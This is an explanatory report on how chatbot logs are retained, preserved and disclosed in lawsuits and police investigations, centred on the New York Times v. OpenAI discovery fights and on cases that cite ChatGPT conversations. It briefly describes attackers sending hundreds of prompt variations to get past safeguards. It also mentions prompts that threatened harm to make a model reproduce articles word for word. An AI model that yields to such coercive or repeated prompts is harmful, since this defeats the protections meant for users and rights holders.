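# Legal exposure of chatbot logs and its effect on user candor

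## What record does a chatbot conversation leave, and who can demand it?

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on servers, so whatever a user types leaves the user's device and enters a company's records. The stored record of a conversation, called its log, contains the user's prompts, the model's outputs, and data such as the time and the account. Because a company holds the log, a judge can order the company to keep it, and an opponent in a lawsuit or police with a warrant can sometimes obtain it. Legal exposure is the possibility that the law requires or allows someone to keep a log, disclose it or use it as evidence.

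The main case so far is a 2025 preservation order, a court order to keep data that might be evidence. A federal court in New York, hearing a copyright suit by The New York Times against OpenAI, ordered the company to keep even chats that users had deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), that obligation ended in September. The case matters beyond privacy because AI companies train new models on some of their users' conversations and on users' ratings of the answers. If people who know about the legal exposure tell chatbots less, or are less truthful with them, later models learn from poorer data.

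### One conversation, from prompt to erasure

In a hypothetical case, a father in a custody dispute uses a free personal account to tell ChatGPT that he has been drinking most nights since the separation, and asks whether a judge would hold it against him.

Under its *US privacy policy* (May 2026 version), OpenAI collects more than the text of a conversation. It also collects the user's IP address (the number of their internet connection), the date and time of the request, details of their browser and device, and their general location. The account supplies their name and contact details. Someone who reads the full log could therefore learn what the user asked, when, on what device and roughly where. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists even more, including the model's "thinking steps" and material from connected services, which can include a user's email.

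The chat then stays in his history until he deletes it, even if he archives it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Deleting it removes it from his account immediately and permanently, but OpenAI may take up to 30 days to erase it from its systems. The company will keep the chat longer if security or a legal obligation requires it, and deletion does not affect a copy that OpenAI has already de-identified (stripped of identifying details) and detached from his account. If he uploaded his court papers and saved the file separately, the file remains until he deletes it too.

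Data sharing for training is a separate setting. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* explains that it is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, and that switching it off protects only new conversations. Even after a user opts out, rating an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down allows the company to train on the entire conversation around it, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. So if the father clicks thumbs down on an unhelpful reply about custody, OpenAI may train on the paragraph about his drinking too. OpenAI does take steps to reduce the personal information in its training data first.

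OpenAI also lets a limited number of staff and contractors view user content to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters, or improve its models if the user has not opted out of that use.

Deleting a conversation does not remove it from a model already trained on it. Anthropic says in *How long do you store my data?* that it will not use a deleted Claude chat for future training, but that the data stays in training runs already under way and in models already trained.

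### How the consumer settings compare

The three companies' policies for personal accounts are broadly similar, but the differences matter to someone who wants a chat erased.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Stay until the user deletes them | User can delete them at any time | Expire after 18 months by default; user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| After the user deletes | Erasure within 30 days, with exceptions | Erasure within 30 days, with exceptions | Chats that human reviewers have seen stay for up to 3 years, detached from the account |
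| Use in training | On by default; user can opt out for new chats | User can switch it off; while it is on, de-identified data may stay for up to 5 years | On while the "Keep Activity" setting is on |
| Temporary mode | Copy for up to 30 days; no training | "Incognito"; no training | Copy for 72 hours; no training |

Google, unlike OpenAI, sets an expiry date for old chats, but deleting a Gemini chat may not remove every copy, because a reviewer may already have one. Google asks users not to enter confidential information that they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Anthropic's long retention periods are tied to particular events. If its automated systems flag a chat as violating its usage rules, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven.

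Christakis's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* compared these three chatbots with Grok and DeepSeek and found that all five companies train on consumer chats by default. Anthropic was the last to adopt this default, in September 2025. He also points out that the settings combine choices a user might want to make separately. Turning off Keep Activity in Gemini generally stops the service from saving chats, so a person who wants to return next week to a long conversation about a diagnosis has to leave the setting on and accept that the chats may be reused. With Claude, allowing training can extend retention from 30 days to five years, though deleting the chat overrides the longer period.

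The periods in the table are the companies' promises, but all three reserve the right to keep chats longer when the law requires it.

### Temporary, business and API chats

A temporary chat stays out of the user's history, but it still produces a log, which the company normally deletes after a short period. If a demand arrived ten days after the father's conversation, the ChatGPT copy could still exist, while the Gemini copy would ordinarily have been deleted after three days. Staff may also see temporary chats, since Google uses human reviewers for safety purposes even in this mode. If a ChatGPT user saves a temporary chat, it is then kept under the same rules as an ordinary one.

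Business accounts come with stronger promises about training, but the employer may also be able to see the chats. OpenAI does not train on business customers' content by default. However, according to its *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, an employer's administrator may be able to read, export, keep or delete an employee's chats. The owners of a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace can set their own retention period, of 90 days or more. On work and school Gemini accounts, the administrator also controls the activity settings, and the user may not be able to find out how long the chats are kept. If the father had used his office account, anyone seeking the log could also have asked his employer for it.

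Developers build a company's model into their own software through an application programming interface (API). OpenAI's *Your data* describes abuse-detection logs that may contain prompts and answers, which the company keeps for up to 30 days by default. Some API features also store conversations until the developer deletes them. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* also sets a 30-day limit for API inputs and outputs, with exceptions for legal duties and rule violations. Neither limit covers what the developer keeps, so a person who confides in a wellness app built on one of these models may leave one log with the model company and another with the app's maker.

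Some business customers can arrange zero data retention, under which the model company does not store prompts or answers. This is the strongest protection available, because a court cannot compel a company to produce something it never kept. It has become harder to get since June 9, 2026, when Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models on every platform that offers them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks show up only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt hoping that one gets through. Its *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2, which is generally available, as subject to the requirement, though the company is offering eligible business customers a transitional way to keep zero retention.

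### The legal tools

American law has separate tools for making someone keep a record and for making someone hand it over.

A person or company that faces a lawsuit, or has good reason to expect one, must preserve material that might be relevant, even if it would normally delete that material on a schedule. If the parties disagree about how far this duty goes, a judge can settle it with a preservation order. Preservation keeps the record available for later requests but does not by itself disclose anything to the other side.

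Requests for chat logs come mostly during discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material when the other side requests it. In the custody case, the mother's lawyer could ask the father for his chats without approaching OpenAI, since ChatGPT lets users export their history.

A subpoena is a formal demand for documents or testimony, and it can go to someone outside the dispute. A lawyer or prosecutor can often issue one without a judge's approval. To get a search warrant, the police must show a judge probable cause, meaning good grounds to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Which of the two the authorities use determines how much of a log they get. OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* links subpoenas to account information, such as a name, an email address and payment details, and search warrants to the text and files of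 conversations. In its policy for government requests, OpenAI (2025) commits to releasing user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury.

Three further rules limit the damage. Proportionality means that discovery must be worth its burden, with privacy as one factor. In a letter asking the judge to reconsider the preservation order, OpenAI (2025) argued that the order failed this test because the company already held tens of billions of conversations, far more than any expert could review. The parties would have to work from a sample anyway, it said, so the deleted chats would add nothing. This is one side's argument, and it holds only if deleted chats resemble the ones people keep. A protective order limits who may see the material a party has produced and what they may do with it. De-identification removes names and other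 identifying details before anyone else reads the logs. This makes people harder to recognize, but not impossible, because they describe themselves in the text. With the father's name and email address removed, his message may still mention the date of his hearing, the town and the ages of his children. OpenAI has committed not to re-identify such data, except where the law requires it.

### Many people's logs, or one person's

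These tools serve two kinds of demand. One is bulk disclosure, in which a litigant wants many users' logs to learn something about the product, such as how often a chatbot reproduces newspaper articles. The litigant doesn't need to know who the users are, so de-identification and a protective order work well, and the chance that a lawyer will read any particular person's chat closely may be small. But the demand includes the chats of people who have no part in the dispute.

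A targeted demand seeks a particular person's chats, so a detective or lawyer would have no use for a version without the name. Such a demand affects few people but can do each of them great harm. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 government requests for the content of conversations and disclosed data in response to 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. It also disclosed account information, without content, for 307 accounts. These numbers are tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use the company's services, but they exclude demands in civil suits, chats that the police find on a phone, and chats that an opposing party gets directly from the user.

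A person could reasonably not mind having their chats included in an anonymous sample of millions of users, yet worry a good deal about a divorce lawyer obtaining their chat logs. Evidence about how people react to one kind of disclosure does not necessarily apply to the other.

### Candor, and how the record could lose it

Candor is how fully and truthfully a user tells a chatbot, or its feedback form, what is relevant. It can fall in four ways.

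The father could ask how custody hearings work without mentioning alcohol. The log would then contain an ordinary question, with no sign that he left anything out.

He could disguise it by asking on behalf of "a friend" or changing the details that would identify him. This puts false information in the record, and the advice may fit his real situation less well. Chatbots recommend a version of this tactic. When Christakis asked five of them how likely unpublished academic ideas were to leak to other users, all five called the risk very low and then proposed precautions, including calling the new idea "Concept X".

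He could move to a less recorded channel, such as a temporary chat, another company's product, a model on his own computer, or a lawyer's office, and he may be as frank there as ever. After the 2025 order, the software engineer Simon Willison predicted that OpenAI's paying API customers might well switch to providers whose retention policies the order did not affect, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. The prediction did not include a count of how many customers switched.

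Or he could tell the chatbot everything but hold back on feedback. He might not rate the answer, because a rating may send the whole conversation along with it, or he might give a rating that does not reflect what he thought. The conversation is still complete, but the company does not learn whether he found the answer good.

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful speech or inquiry because they fear being watched or penalized. People also withhold information from chatbots for other reasons: they are embarrassed, they dislike advertising, they fear hackers, or the detail doesn't matter to the question. To attribute the withholding to legal exposure, a researcher would have to show that the prospect of disclosure caused it.

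The worry about future models depends on a chain of four steps. Logs are legally exposed; users learn that they are; those users change what they say, where they say it or how they rate the answers; and the conversations and ratings that companies train on change as a result. The policies and legal rules above establish the first step, but any of the others could fail. Users who have never heard of discovery can't react to it, and some who have may need help too badly to care. The last step also depends on the account. A lawyer who grows cautious on a firm's business account doesn't change the training data, because by default the company doesn't train on those chats. The father has a free account with the default settings, which allow training, so opening a temporary chat keeps his conversation out of the training data.

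## What was OpenAI ordered to keep and hand over in the New York Times case?

In the summer of 2025, a temporary chat would not have given the father the protection that OpenAI's policy described. From mid-May to late September, a court order required the company to keep consumer chats that it would normally have erased, including temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. After a second dispute in the same case, OpenAI gave its opponents 20 million conversations from histories that users had left in place. The law firm Anderson Kill describes the sample as excluding temporary chats, deleted chats and ChatGPT Enterprise logs. The sample therefore mostly left out the chats that OpenAI had been ordered to keep.

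### How chat logs became evidence

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, alleging that OpenAI copied millions of Times articles to train its models and that ChatGPT reproduces articles for people who have not paid to read them. Users' conversations matter to the second allegation because the logs would contain any such reproductions. Other publishers, including the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting, brought similar suits, and so did a class of authors. The cases now proceed together in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, where the publishers litigate jointly as the "News Plaintiffs".

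Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang manages discovery. District Judge Sidney H. Stein presides over the litigation, and he can overturn her discovery rulings only if they are clearly erroneous or contrary to law. OpenAI took both disputes to him and lost both. Because that standard is deferential, the fact that he upheld her rulings does not mean he would have decided the same way.

The publishers first asked for a blanket preservation order in January 2025, and Wang turned them down. But she asked OpenAI whether it could set aside or anonymize the chats of users who had requested deletion, and whether any law prevented it from doing so. OpenAI's lawyers said they were reluctant to accept a "preserve everything" request, citing users' wishes and privacy laws around the world, but Wang did not think this answered her question.

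### The preservation order of May 13, 2025

The publishers renewed their request in May, suggesting in a letter that the volume of deleted conversations was significant. On May 13, Wang (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on until she ordered otherwise. The order applied even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

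In its June 3 objection to Stein, OpenAI (2025) said the order covered the text of prompts and answers in ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro, and in the API. OpenAI ordinarily purged deleted and temporary chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them, separately from its other data. The order applied only to future deletions, so it could not restore anything OpenAI had already erased, and it gave the publishers no access to the stored data.

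OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider two days later, and on May 16 Wang (2025) refused but left the company free to try again. Neither side disputed that ChatGPT logs as a whole were relevant. OpenAI argued that deleted chats would add nothing to a sample, and Wang replied that this assumed they were like the rest. In January, she had described to the company a hypothetical user who finds a way around the Times's paywall through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to delete everything. "Isn't that directly the problem?" she asked. If enough users did this, a sample of the remaining chats would make infringement look rarer than it was. Statisticians call this selection bias, an error that occurs when the items collected differ systematically from those missing.

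Wang left open whether the order was proportionate. She acknowledged the technical difficulties and OpenAI's contractual obligations to its users. She asked both sides to propose limits on the order, or a way to test whether the deleted chats differed from the others.

In its June objection, OpenAI argued that the publishers had produced no evidence that ordinary readers used ChatGPT to get free articles, let alone that such readers then deleted their chats to "cover their tracks". The Times's lawyers had conceded that the examples in its complaint did not reflect how an average user behaves. Some of the other publishers' examples came from prompts that threatened to kill a kitten or start a thermonuclear war unless the model completed an article word for word. OpenAI also noted that the hypothetical made no sense for the API, where customers on standard terms cannot select individual logs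 for deletion. It complained that Wang had ruled the day after the publishers filed a letter, without giving OpenAI a chance to answer it.

In the same brief, OpenAI made its most direct statement about candor, telling Stein that its promise to process deletions was "absolutely essential to users' ability to engage openly" with its services. It cited a sworn declaration and a collection of public complaints about the order. At least one outsider had also asked to join the case to object, but Wang denied the request on procedural grounds. The complaints are evidence that some people minded the order. But OpenAI had an interest in the claim, and the brief lacks the evidence needed to support it, which is a count of users who left, typed less or stopped mentioning certain subjects after May 13.

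Stein rejected the objection at a hearing on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want their chats erased because they might be infringing copyright with ChatGPT.

This is a judge's view of how people behave when they learn that a court might see their chats, so it is relevant beyond copyright. But calling an inference permissible means only that a judge may reasonably draw it. Stein did not find that users had deleted chats for this reason, and he had no figures for how many might have. People also delete chats for reasons unrelated to copyright, as the father might after asking about his drinking.

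After a hearing on May 27, Wang endorsed OpenAI's proposal to sample chats and check whether those marked for deletion differed from those users kept. OpenAI later ran searches for this exercise. The publishers describe the result in a July 2026 motion, but it is redacted in the public version. Only the parties and the court can see the data that could best test the judges' inference.

### What the October stipulation ended, and what it left in place

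The publishers and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI's general preservation duty would end as of September 26, 2025. The Southern District of New York entered their agreement on October 9 as the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). From September 26, OpenAI could return to its normal deletion practices, with exceptions.

The largest exception covers data the company had already saved. For example, if a user in Ohio deleted a chat in July 2025, the stipulation requires OpenAI to keep it and sets no date for erasing it. OpenAI no longer has to keep such a chat if it came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, because the parties excluded data originating there. A chat deleted in November 2025 would be subject to the usual 30-day deletion period, wherever it came from.

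Under a second, forward-looking exception, OpenAI agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts associated with about 90 web domains named by the publishers, wherever the requests came from, and to discuss adding more. Most of the domains were small news sites, with a few others such as parler.com. The parties also left the ordinary duty to preserve evidence unchanged.

The saved chats are still part of the dispute. Belanger (2026), in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, reported that the publishers wanted the court to stop OpenAI from permanently erasing users' deleted and temporary chats, and to make the company explain whether it could restore already destroyed logs for them to examine.

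### From 120 million logs to 20 million

While the lawyers argued about deleted chats, they also negotiated over the ones OpenAI had kept. In May 2024, the publishers had asked for logs "related to" their content. OpenAI answered that it could not simply look them up. OpenAI (2025) explained in its December 2025 brief to Stein that it compresses old conversations and moves them to offline storage, where only a few details, such as the date, are searchable. To find every chat that mentions The New York Times, it would have to decompress and process billions of them. The two sides therefore agreed to draw a sample.

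The publishers and OpenAI disagreed about how many conversations to include. In May 2025 the publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion, and in July they asked Wang to order OpenAI to produce 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers accepted that number but reserved the right to ask for more. In August they gave OpenAI a list of nearly 20 million conversations chosen from a catalogue of metadata, and OpenAI began retrieving them and removing identifying information.

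In October the publishers demanded the whole sample of 20 million logs. OpenAI said it had only ever agreed to search the sample and hand over the relevant logs, and the publishers accused it of breaking its word.

In an order dated November 7, 2025, Wang held that producing the full sample was appropriate regardless of who was right about the agreement. She gave OpenAI until November 14, or seven days after it finished de-identifying the logs. She wrote that the company had failed to explain why a protective order and its own "exhaustive de-identification" did not protect its users well enough.

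Wang also relied on a California case, *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. The judge there had ordered the company to produce an entire sample of 5 million records. OpenAI had itself cited the case to argue for a smaller sample, so Wang asked why the later order should not guide her as well. In a letter of November 14, OpenAI (2025) replied that Anthropic had volunteered its records without filtering them for relevance, so the California judge had never decided whether a company could be forced to hand over an unfiltered sample. OpenAI added that those records were single prompts with their answers, while its own sample consisted of whole conversations, which may each contain many such pairs and can reveal much more about the person. OpenAI's reading weakens *Concord* as a precedent, but Wang did not need it, since her next order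 gave fuller reasons.

### Why chats about other things counted as relevant

That order, dated December 2 (OpenAI's brief gives December 3), denied reconsideration and addressed relevance and proportionality. Wang found that logs reproducing the publishers' work were relevant to the infringement claim, and that the rest were relevant to OpenAI's fair use defense. Fair use is the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, depending partly on whether the copy harms the market for the original.

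OpenAI had stressed that irrelevant conversations far outnumbered relevant ones. In July, when arguing for a larger sample, the publishers and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations contained relevant outputs, or 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI took this as a concession that at least 99.99% of the logs had nothing to do with the case. The publishers later put the relevant share at 14% to 24%, citing research that classified that proportion of ChatGPT conversations as "seeking information". OpenAI replied that people also seek information about health conditions and how to poach an egg.

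Wang's answer is based on OpenAI's defense, which is that people overwhelmingly use ChatGPT for things that don't compete with newspapers. The egg conversation helps OpenAI prove this. If OpenAI may rely on the general pattern of use, its opponents may examine that pattern. This means a user's chat can become relevant to a lawsuit precisely because it has nothing to do with the subject.

To avoid this, OpenAI proposed searching the sample for the publishers' names and for n-grams (short runs of consecutive words), and handing over any chats that matched a published article. For the rest, it would provide labels from automated classifiers for the kinds of task people bring to ChatGPT, so that nobody outside the company had to read the text. OpenAI noted that the parties had already used all of these methods elsewhere in the case, and that Wang had told them to use classifiers on the API logs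 for privacy reasons. The publishers objected briefly that the plan would intrude on their work product (the material their lawyers prepare for litigation). Choosing search terms with an opponent can reveal what a lawyer is looking for.

OpenAI complained to Stein that neither of Wang's orders mentioned this plan. Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026. He wrote that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to order the least burdensome discovery possible. Belanger reported that he also held that Wang did not have to explain why she rejected the plan, because she had adequately explained why she ordered the whole sample. OpenAI's argument had some support in the federal rules, which require courts to limit discovery when a party can get the same thing by less burdensome means. But it is doubtful that the plan would have given the publishers the same thing, because they would have had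 to rely on OpenAI's classifiers to know what was in the chats they couldn't see.

### The privacy safeguards and OpenAI's objections

Stein held that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. According to a summary in the National Law Review, that balance rested on three safeguards: reducing the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, de-identifying them, and placing them under a protective order.

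OpenAI called the reduction "cold comfort" to the people whose chats were in the sample. A smaller sample lowers the chance that a given person is affected but doesn't help anyone whose chat is in it.

OpenAI had a stronger objection to relying on de-identification. Its witness had stated under oath that the process was not designed to remove private information that doesn't identify anyone, such as medical details, finances, source code or a trading strategy. The company also noted that AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names in 2006, and two Times reporters then identified one of them. Chatbot logs carry the same risk because a conversation usually contains more about a person than a search query does. However, AOL published its data for anyone to download, while OpenAI was giving its logs to lawyers and experts bound by a court order.

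That court order was the third safeguard. OpenAI said on its website that the order let the publishers search the data but barred them from copying or printing anything not directly relevant to the case. OpenAI argued that this protection comes too late, because privacy is harmed as soon as opposing lawyers see a chat. It wrote that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a protective order.

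OpenAI relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 decision of the federal appeals court above Stein's. In that insider-trading case, a trial judge had ordered the defendants to give a regulator thousands of wiretapped conversations, many of them between people with no connection to the case. The appeals court held that the judge had gone too far by not limiting disclosure to relevant conversations, and that a protective order did not fix the problem. Stein found the comparison misplaced because *Rajaratnam* concerned the legality of the wiretaps. He reasoned that ChatGPT users had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI, which keeps them in the normal course of business, so they had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls the government had intercepted.

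This part of the ruling has the widest reach, because every chatbot user gives text to a company voluntarily and nearly every consumer service stores it by default. Other judges do not have to follow Stein, but a lawyer seeking chat logs in another case can quote him.

OpenAI also accused the court of a double standard. It had asked for the Times's logs from ChatExplorer, a tool the newspaper's staff use with OpenAI's models. The Times resisted handing over 82,150 of them, citing the burden and its reporters' privilege to protect their sources, and Wang sided with the newspaper. OpenAI wrote that neither of her orders explained why a party's private chats should be protected when those of uninvolved users were not. The Times was in court to argue for its staff, but the users had only OpenAI, whose interests overlapped with theirs but were not identical.

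Soon after the December order, Wang directed OpenAI to give the same 20 million logs to the authors. Belanger reports that Microsoft had agreed to share 8.1 million logs from its chatbot, Copilot, but the publishers complained that the company would not say when.

### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI produced the sample on December 15, 2025, while its objection was still before Stein. It had first run the 20 million logs through an AI redaction tool with extra layers added, which blacked out text in more than 19 billion places, an average of about 950 per log. At a hearing on January 15, 2026, Wang called the result "mind boggling" and told OpenAI that it had added redactions "to the point that the data is unusable", according to a motion the News Plaintiffs (2026) filed that July. OpenAI described its redactions as "intentionally robust".

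A week later the company produced a version with fewer redactions. The publishers say that many remain, including some that cover the publishers' own names and web domains, which makes it harder to search for their articles. The heavy redaction gave users some privacy, but only while the court allowed it.

### The 88 million further logs

On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more ChatGPT logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, so they are a likely place to find such reproductions. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe them as "recently discovered" anonymous conversations. The parties were to settle the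 privacy terms at a confidential conference. Wang's order, quoted in the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), called for a protocol to de-identify the logs in light of her decisions about the first 20 million.

In their July motion, the publishers mainly discuss a dataset of 78 million conversations, but they also describe another of 10 million. They say OpenAI had assembled the larger one by June 2023 for an internal program called Project Giraffe, which tested how often its models repeated text from their training data. OpenAI opposed handing over the datasets, calling them incomplete and unrepresentative and saying they came from the same body of conversations as the 20 million. Then in May 2026 it told the publishers that the 78 million had been available to them since April 2025, on a computer set up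 for inspecting training data. The publishers allege that OpenAI had either disclosed the dataset by accident or buried it.

The Giraffe logs differ from the 20 million because OpenAI had made a de-identified copy of them for its own use, and under its current policy, deleting a chat does not affect such a copy. A ChatGPT conversation from early 2023 that the user deleted a year later may therefore still be in a dataset that lawyers can search.

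### The sanctions motion

In March, Wang found that Vincent Monaco, the employee OpenAI had chosen to testify on its behalf, was "not sufficiently or properly prepared" and that the company's objections had obstructed the questioning. She put off deciding whether to impose sanctions and had Monaco testify again in April.

On July 9, 2026, the publishers asked for sanctions on a much longer list of grounds. Their central allegation is that OpenAI misled the court for two years by saying it could not search its logs. They say OpenAI had already built search tools and used them for Project Giraffe. If they are right, the sampling process and the disclosure of millions of unrelated chats may have been unnecessary.

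They also allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, and kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order. They cite the sample as evidence. More than a million of the conversations they had picked, about 5%, were gone when OpenAI went to extract them, and the company replaced them with others. It replaced 731,402 more because of what it called a processing error. The publishers say the replacements skewed the sample away from conversations in which ChatGPT fetched live web pages, where they expect to find their articles.

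The publishers had earlier accused OpenAI of destroying about a third of all conversation data in the month after the suit began. OpenAI denies deleting anything in response to the litigation, and told Stein in June 2025 that it was already preserving consumer and API text as the order required. That is hard to reconcile with a million missing conversations. The public version of the motion redacts most of Monaco's testimony on this, so outsiders can't check the publishers' account of what he admitted.

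The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs for any purpose, to treat it as established that ChatGPT systematically reproduces their work, to tell the jury so, and to make OpenAI pay their costs. OpenAI responded on August 14, arguing that the publishers had based their request on routine discovery practices and a mischaracterization of events, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). Apart from the March finding, the publishers' account remains an allegation unless a judge adopts it.

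OpenAI has meanwhile used the sample to oppose the publishers' request for judgment without a trial on the training claims. It told the court on October 23 that its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in the 20 million conversations. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarizes the brief, in which OpenAI also says the publishers' own experts found similarly tiny rates. The court had not yet ruled on the request.

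Twenty-four in 20 million is about one in 830,000. The count is far below the 200 to 1,200 relevant conversations implied by the publishers' estimate, but it covers only verbatim copies, not close paraphrases or other outputs they might complain of. It also comes from OpenAI's side, and from a sample that the publishers say OpenAI has distorted. Still, the figure supports Wang's reasoning about relevance. OpenAI had called nearly all of these conversations irrelevant a year earlier, but it now needs them to calculate how rare copying is.

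### The odds for one user

The court put the sample at under 0.05% of the logs that OpenAI had retained. If it was exactly 0.05% and every retained conversation was equally likely to be picked, each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of being included. A user with *n* retained conversations then had a probability of 1 − 0.9995ⁿ of having at least one in the sample.

| Retained conversations | Chance that at least one was drawn |
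|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 500 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 39% |

A user's chance of having at least one conversation taken passes one half at about 1,400 conversations, which a person who opened two new chats a day would reach in just under two years. Among users with 500 conversations who had any taken, nearly nine in ten would have had only one taken. A stranger reading that one chat would not have the rest of the user's history to help identify them.

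Some press reports gave the share as 0.5%, which is ten times too high. 20 million conversations would be 0.5% of only 4 billion, and OpenAI held tens of billions. The error would raise the chance that a user with 100 conversations had at least one in the sample from about 5% to 39%.

Assuming uniform sampling is a simplification. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the sample was random but came only from December 2022 to November 2024, and left out business, education and API customers. Anyone who started using ChatGPT in 2025 could not be in it. If the court's percentage counts later conversations among the retained logs, the rate within the sampled months was higher than 0.05%. If half of the retained logs were from outside those months, the rate inside them would have been 0.1%, and a user with 100 conversations from that period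 would have had a nearly 10% chance of appearing in the sample. The rate may also have varied by month. If the publishers picked similar numbers of chats from each month, a chat from early 2023, when ChatGPT had far fewer users, was more likely to be chosen than one from late 2024.

The table also leaves out the 88 million. Project Giraffe's main dataset was nearly four times the size of the sample. OpenAI had assembled it by June 2023, so its conversations must all come from ChatGPT's first seven months or so. People who used ChatGPT in that period, more than two years before the preservation order made the news, therefore faced a higher risk than the table shows.

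## How do the police and opponents in court get one person's chats?

A detective investigating a suspect, or a mother's lawyer in a custody case, wants one named person's chats. Either can often get them from that person's own phone or account without going to the chatbot company.

| Route | Who must approve it | What it can reach | Does the user find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of a phone or computer | A judge, unless the owner consents | Chats that the app shows or the device stores | Usually, because police have the device |
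| Discovery from a user who is a party to the case | Nobody in advance; a judge if the parties disagree | Relevant chats that the user can still retrieve | Yes, because the request goes to the user |
| Subpoena or warrant served on the company | Often no judge for a subpoena; a judge for a warrant | Account data with a subpoena, conversations with a warrant | Usually, unless the law forbids the company to tell |
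| Emergency request to the company | The company | What the company considers necessary to prevent death or serious injury | Perhaps only afterwards |
| Lawsuit against the company | Nobody in advance; a judge if the parties disagree | Relevant records, from one account to millions | Not necessarily |

### Searching the user's own phone

In September 2025, police in Springfield, Missouri, suspected a student named Ryan Schaefer of damaging 17 cars in a campus parking lot the month before. He agreed to let them search his phone. In ChatGPT they found messages from about 3:47 a.m. on the night of the damage, in which he asked what would happen if he had smashed up several cars and whether anyone could know it was him. The police arrested him several days later based on those messages. He pleaded guilty to felony property damage, and in July 2026 a judge sentenced him to five years of probation.

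*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) describes the case as part of a Washington Post review. The newspaper searched public records and local news stories and found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. That is a minimum, because police and civil litigants do not have to present everything they collect. The cases are also unlikely to be typical, since reporters are more likely to notice cases with striking chats.

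The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search a phone, even after they arrest its owner. They don't need one if the owner consents to the search. Michael Price, who directs litigation at the Fourth Amendment Center of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told the Post that chats often end up in criminal cases this way and that "most people consent."

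An unlocked phone with a signed-in chatbot app can show the user's entire saved history. Deleting a chat hides it from an officer scrolling through the app, though the company may still hold a copy. A warrant normally limits what the police may look for, but a person who voluntarily hands over a phone may set no limits. The Claude chats in the prosecution of Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, also came from devices, but the police had a warrant.

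### Asking the user in a lawsuit

The mother's lawyer doesn't need a judge's permission to send the father a written request for any chats about his drinking or his care of the children. He must search his account and hand over the relevant chats, or object that the request is too broad. If he objects, a judge decides. If he ignores a court order to produce the chats, the judge can penalize him.

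In one of the Post's cases, a boy identified in court filings as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, alleging that their apps had caused him years of social media addiction and mental health problems. His claim put his state of mind at issue, and the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT conversations and put them in the public record. In one from October 2024, when he was 14, he told the chatbot that his father expected him to get a million-dollar settlement and had asked what would make him happy if the money didn't. The boy wanted to know what his father meant.

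He later settled with three of the companies and dropped his claim against Meta. His lawyer, Mike Morgan, said the chats had "no bearing" on how the case ended, so any harm came from the exposure itself. Morgan also said that a 15-year-old may type things into a chatbot that he would not tell a therapist, a parent or a friend, without realizing that they could end up in an expert's report. This plausibly explains why such logs are so revealing, but it comes from the boy's own lawyer and describes someone who was candid because he did not know the chats could be exposed.

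In another case, a Michigan tire salesman seems to have been candid with ChatGPT even during a lawsuit. His former employer had sued him for allegedly soliciting its customers after he joined a rival. After several months of discovery, his lawyer volunteered a complete search of his devices to show he had nothing to hide. It turned up a conversation in which he had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could still retrieve an email he had deleted, and whether it could do so under a court-ordered subpoena. The employer called this evidence of tampering. In August 2026 the judge found "compelling evidence" that he had intentionally held back information, and ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees.

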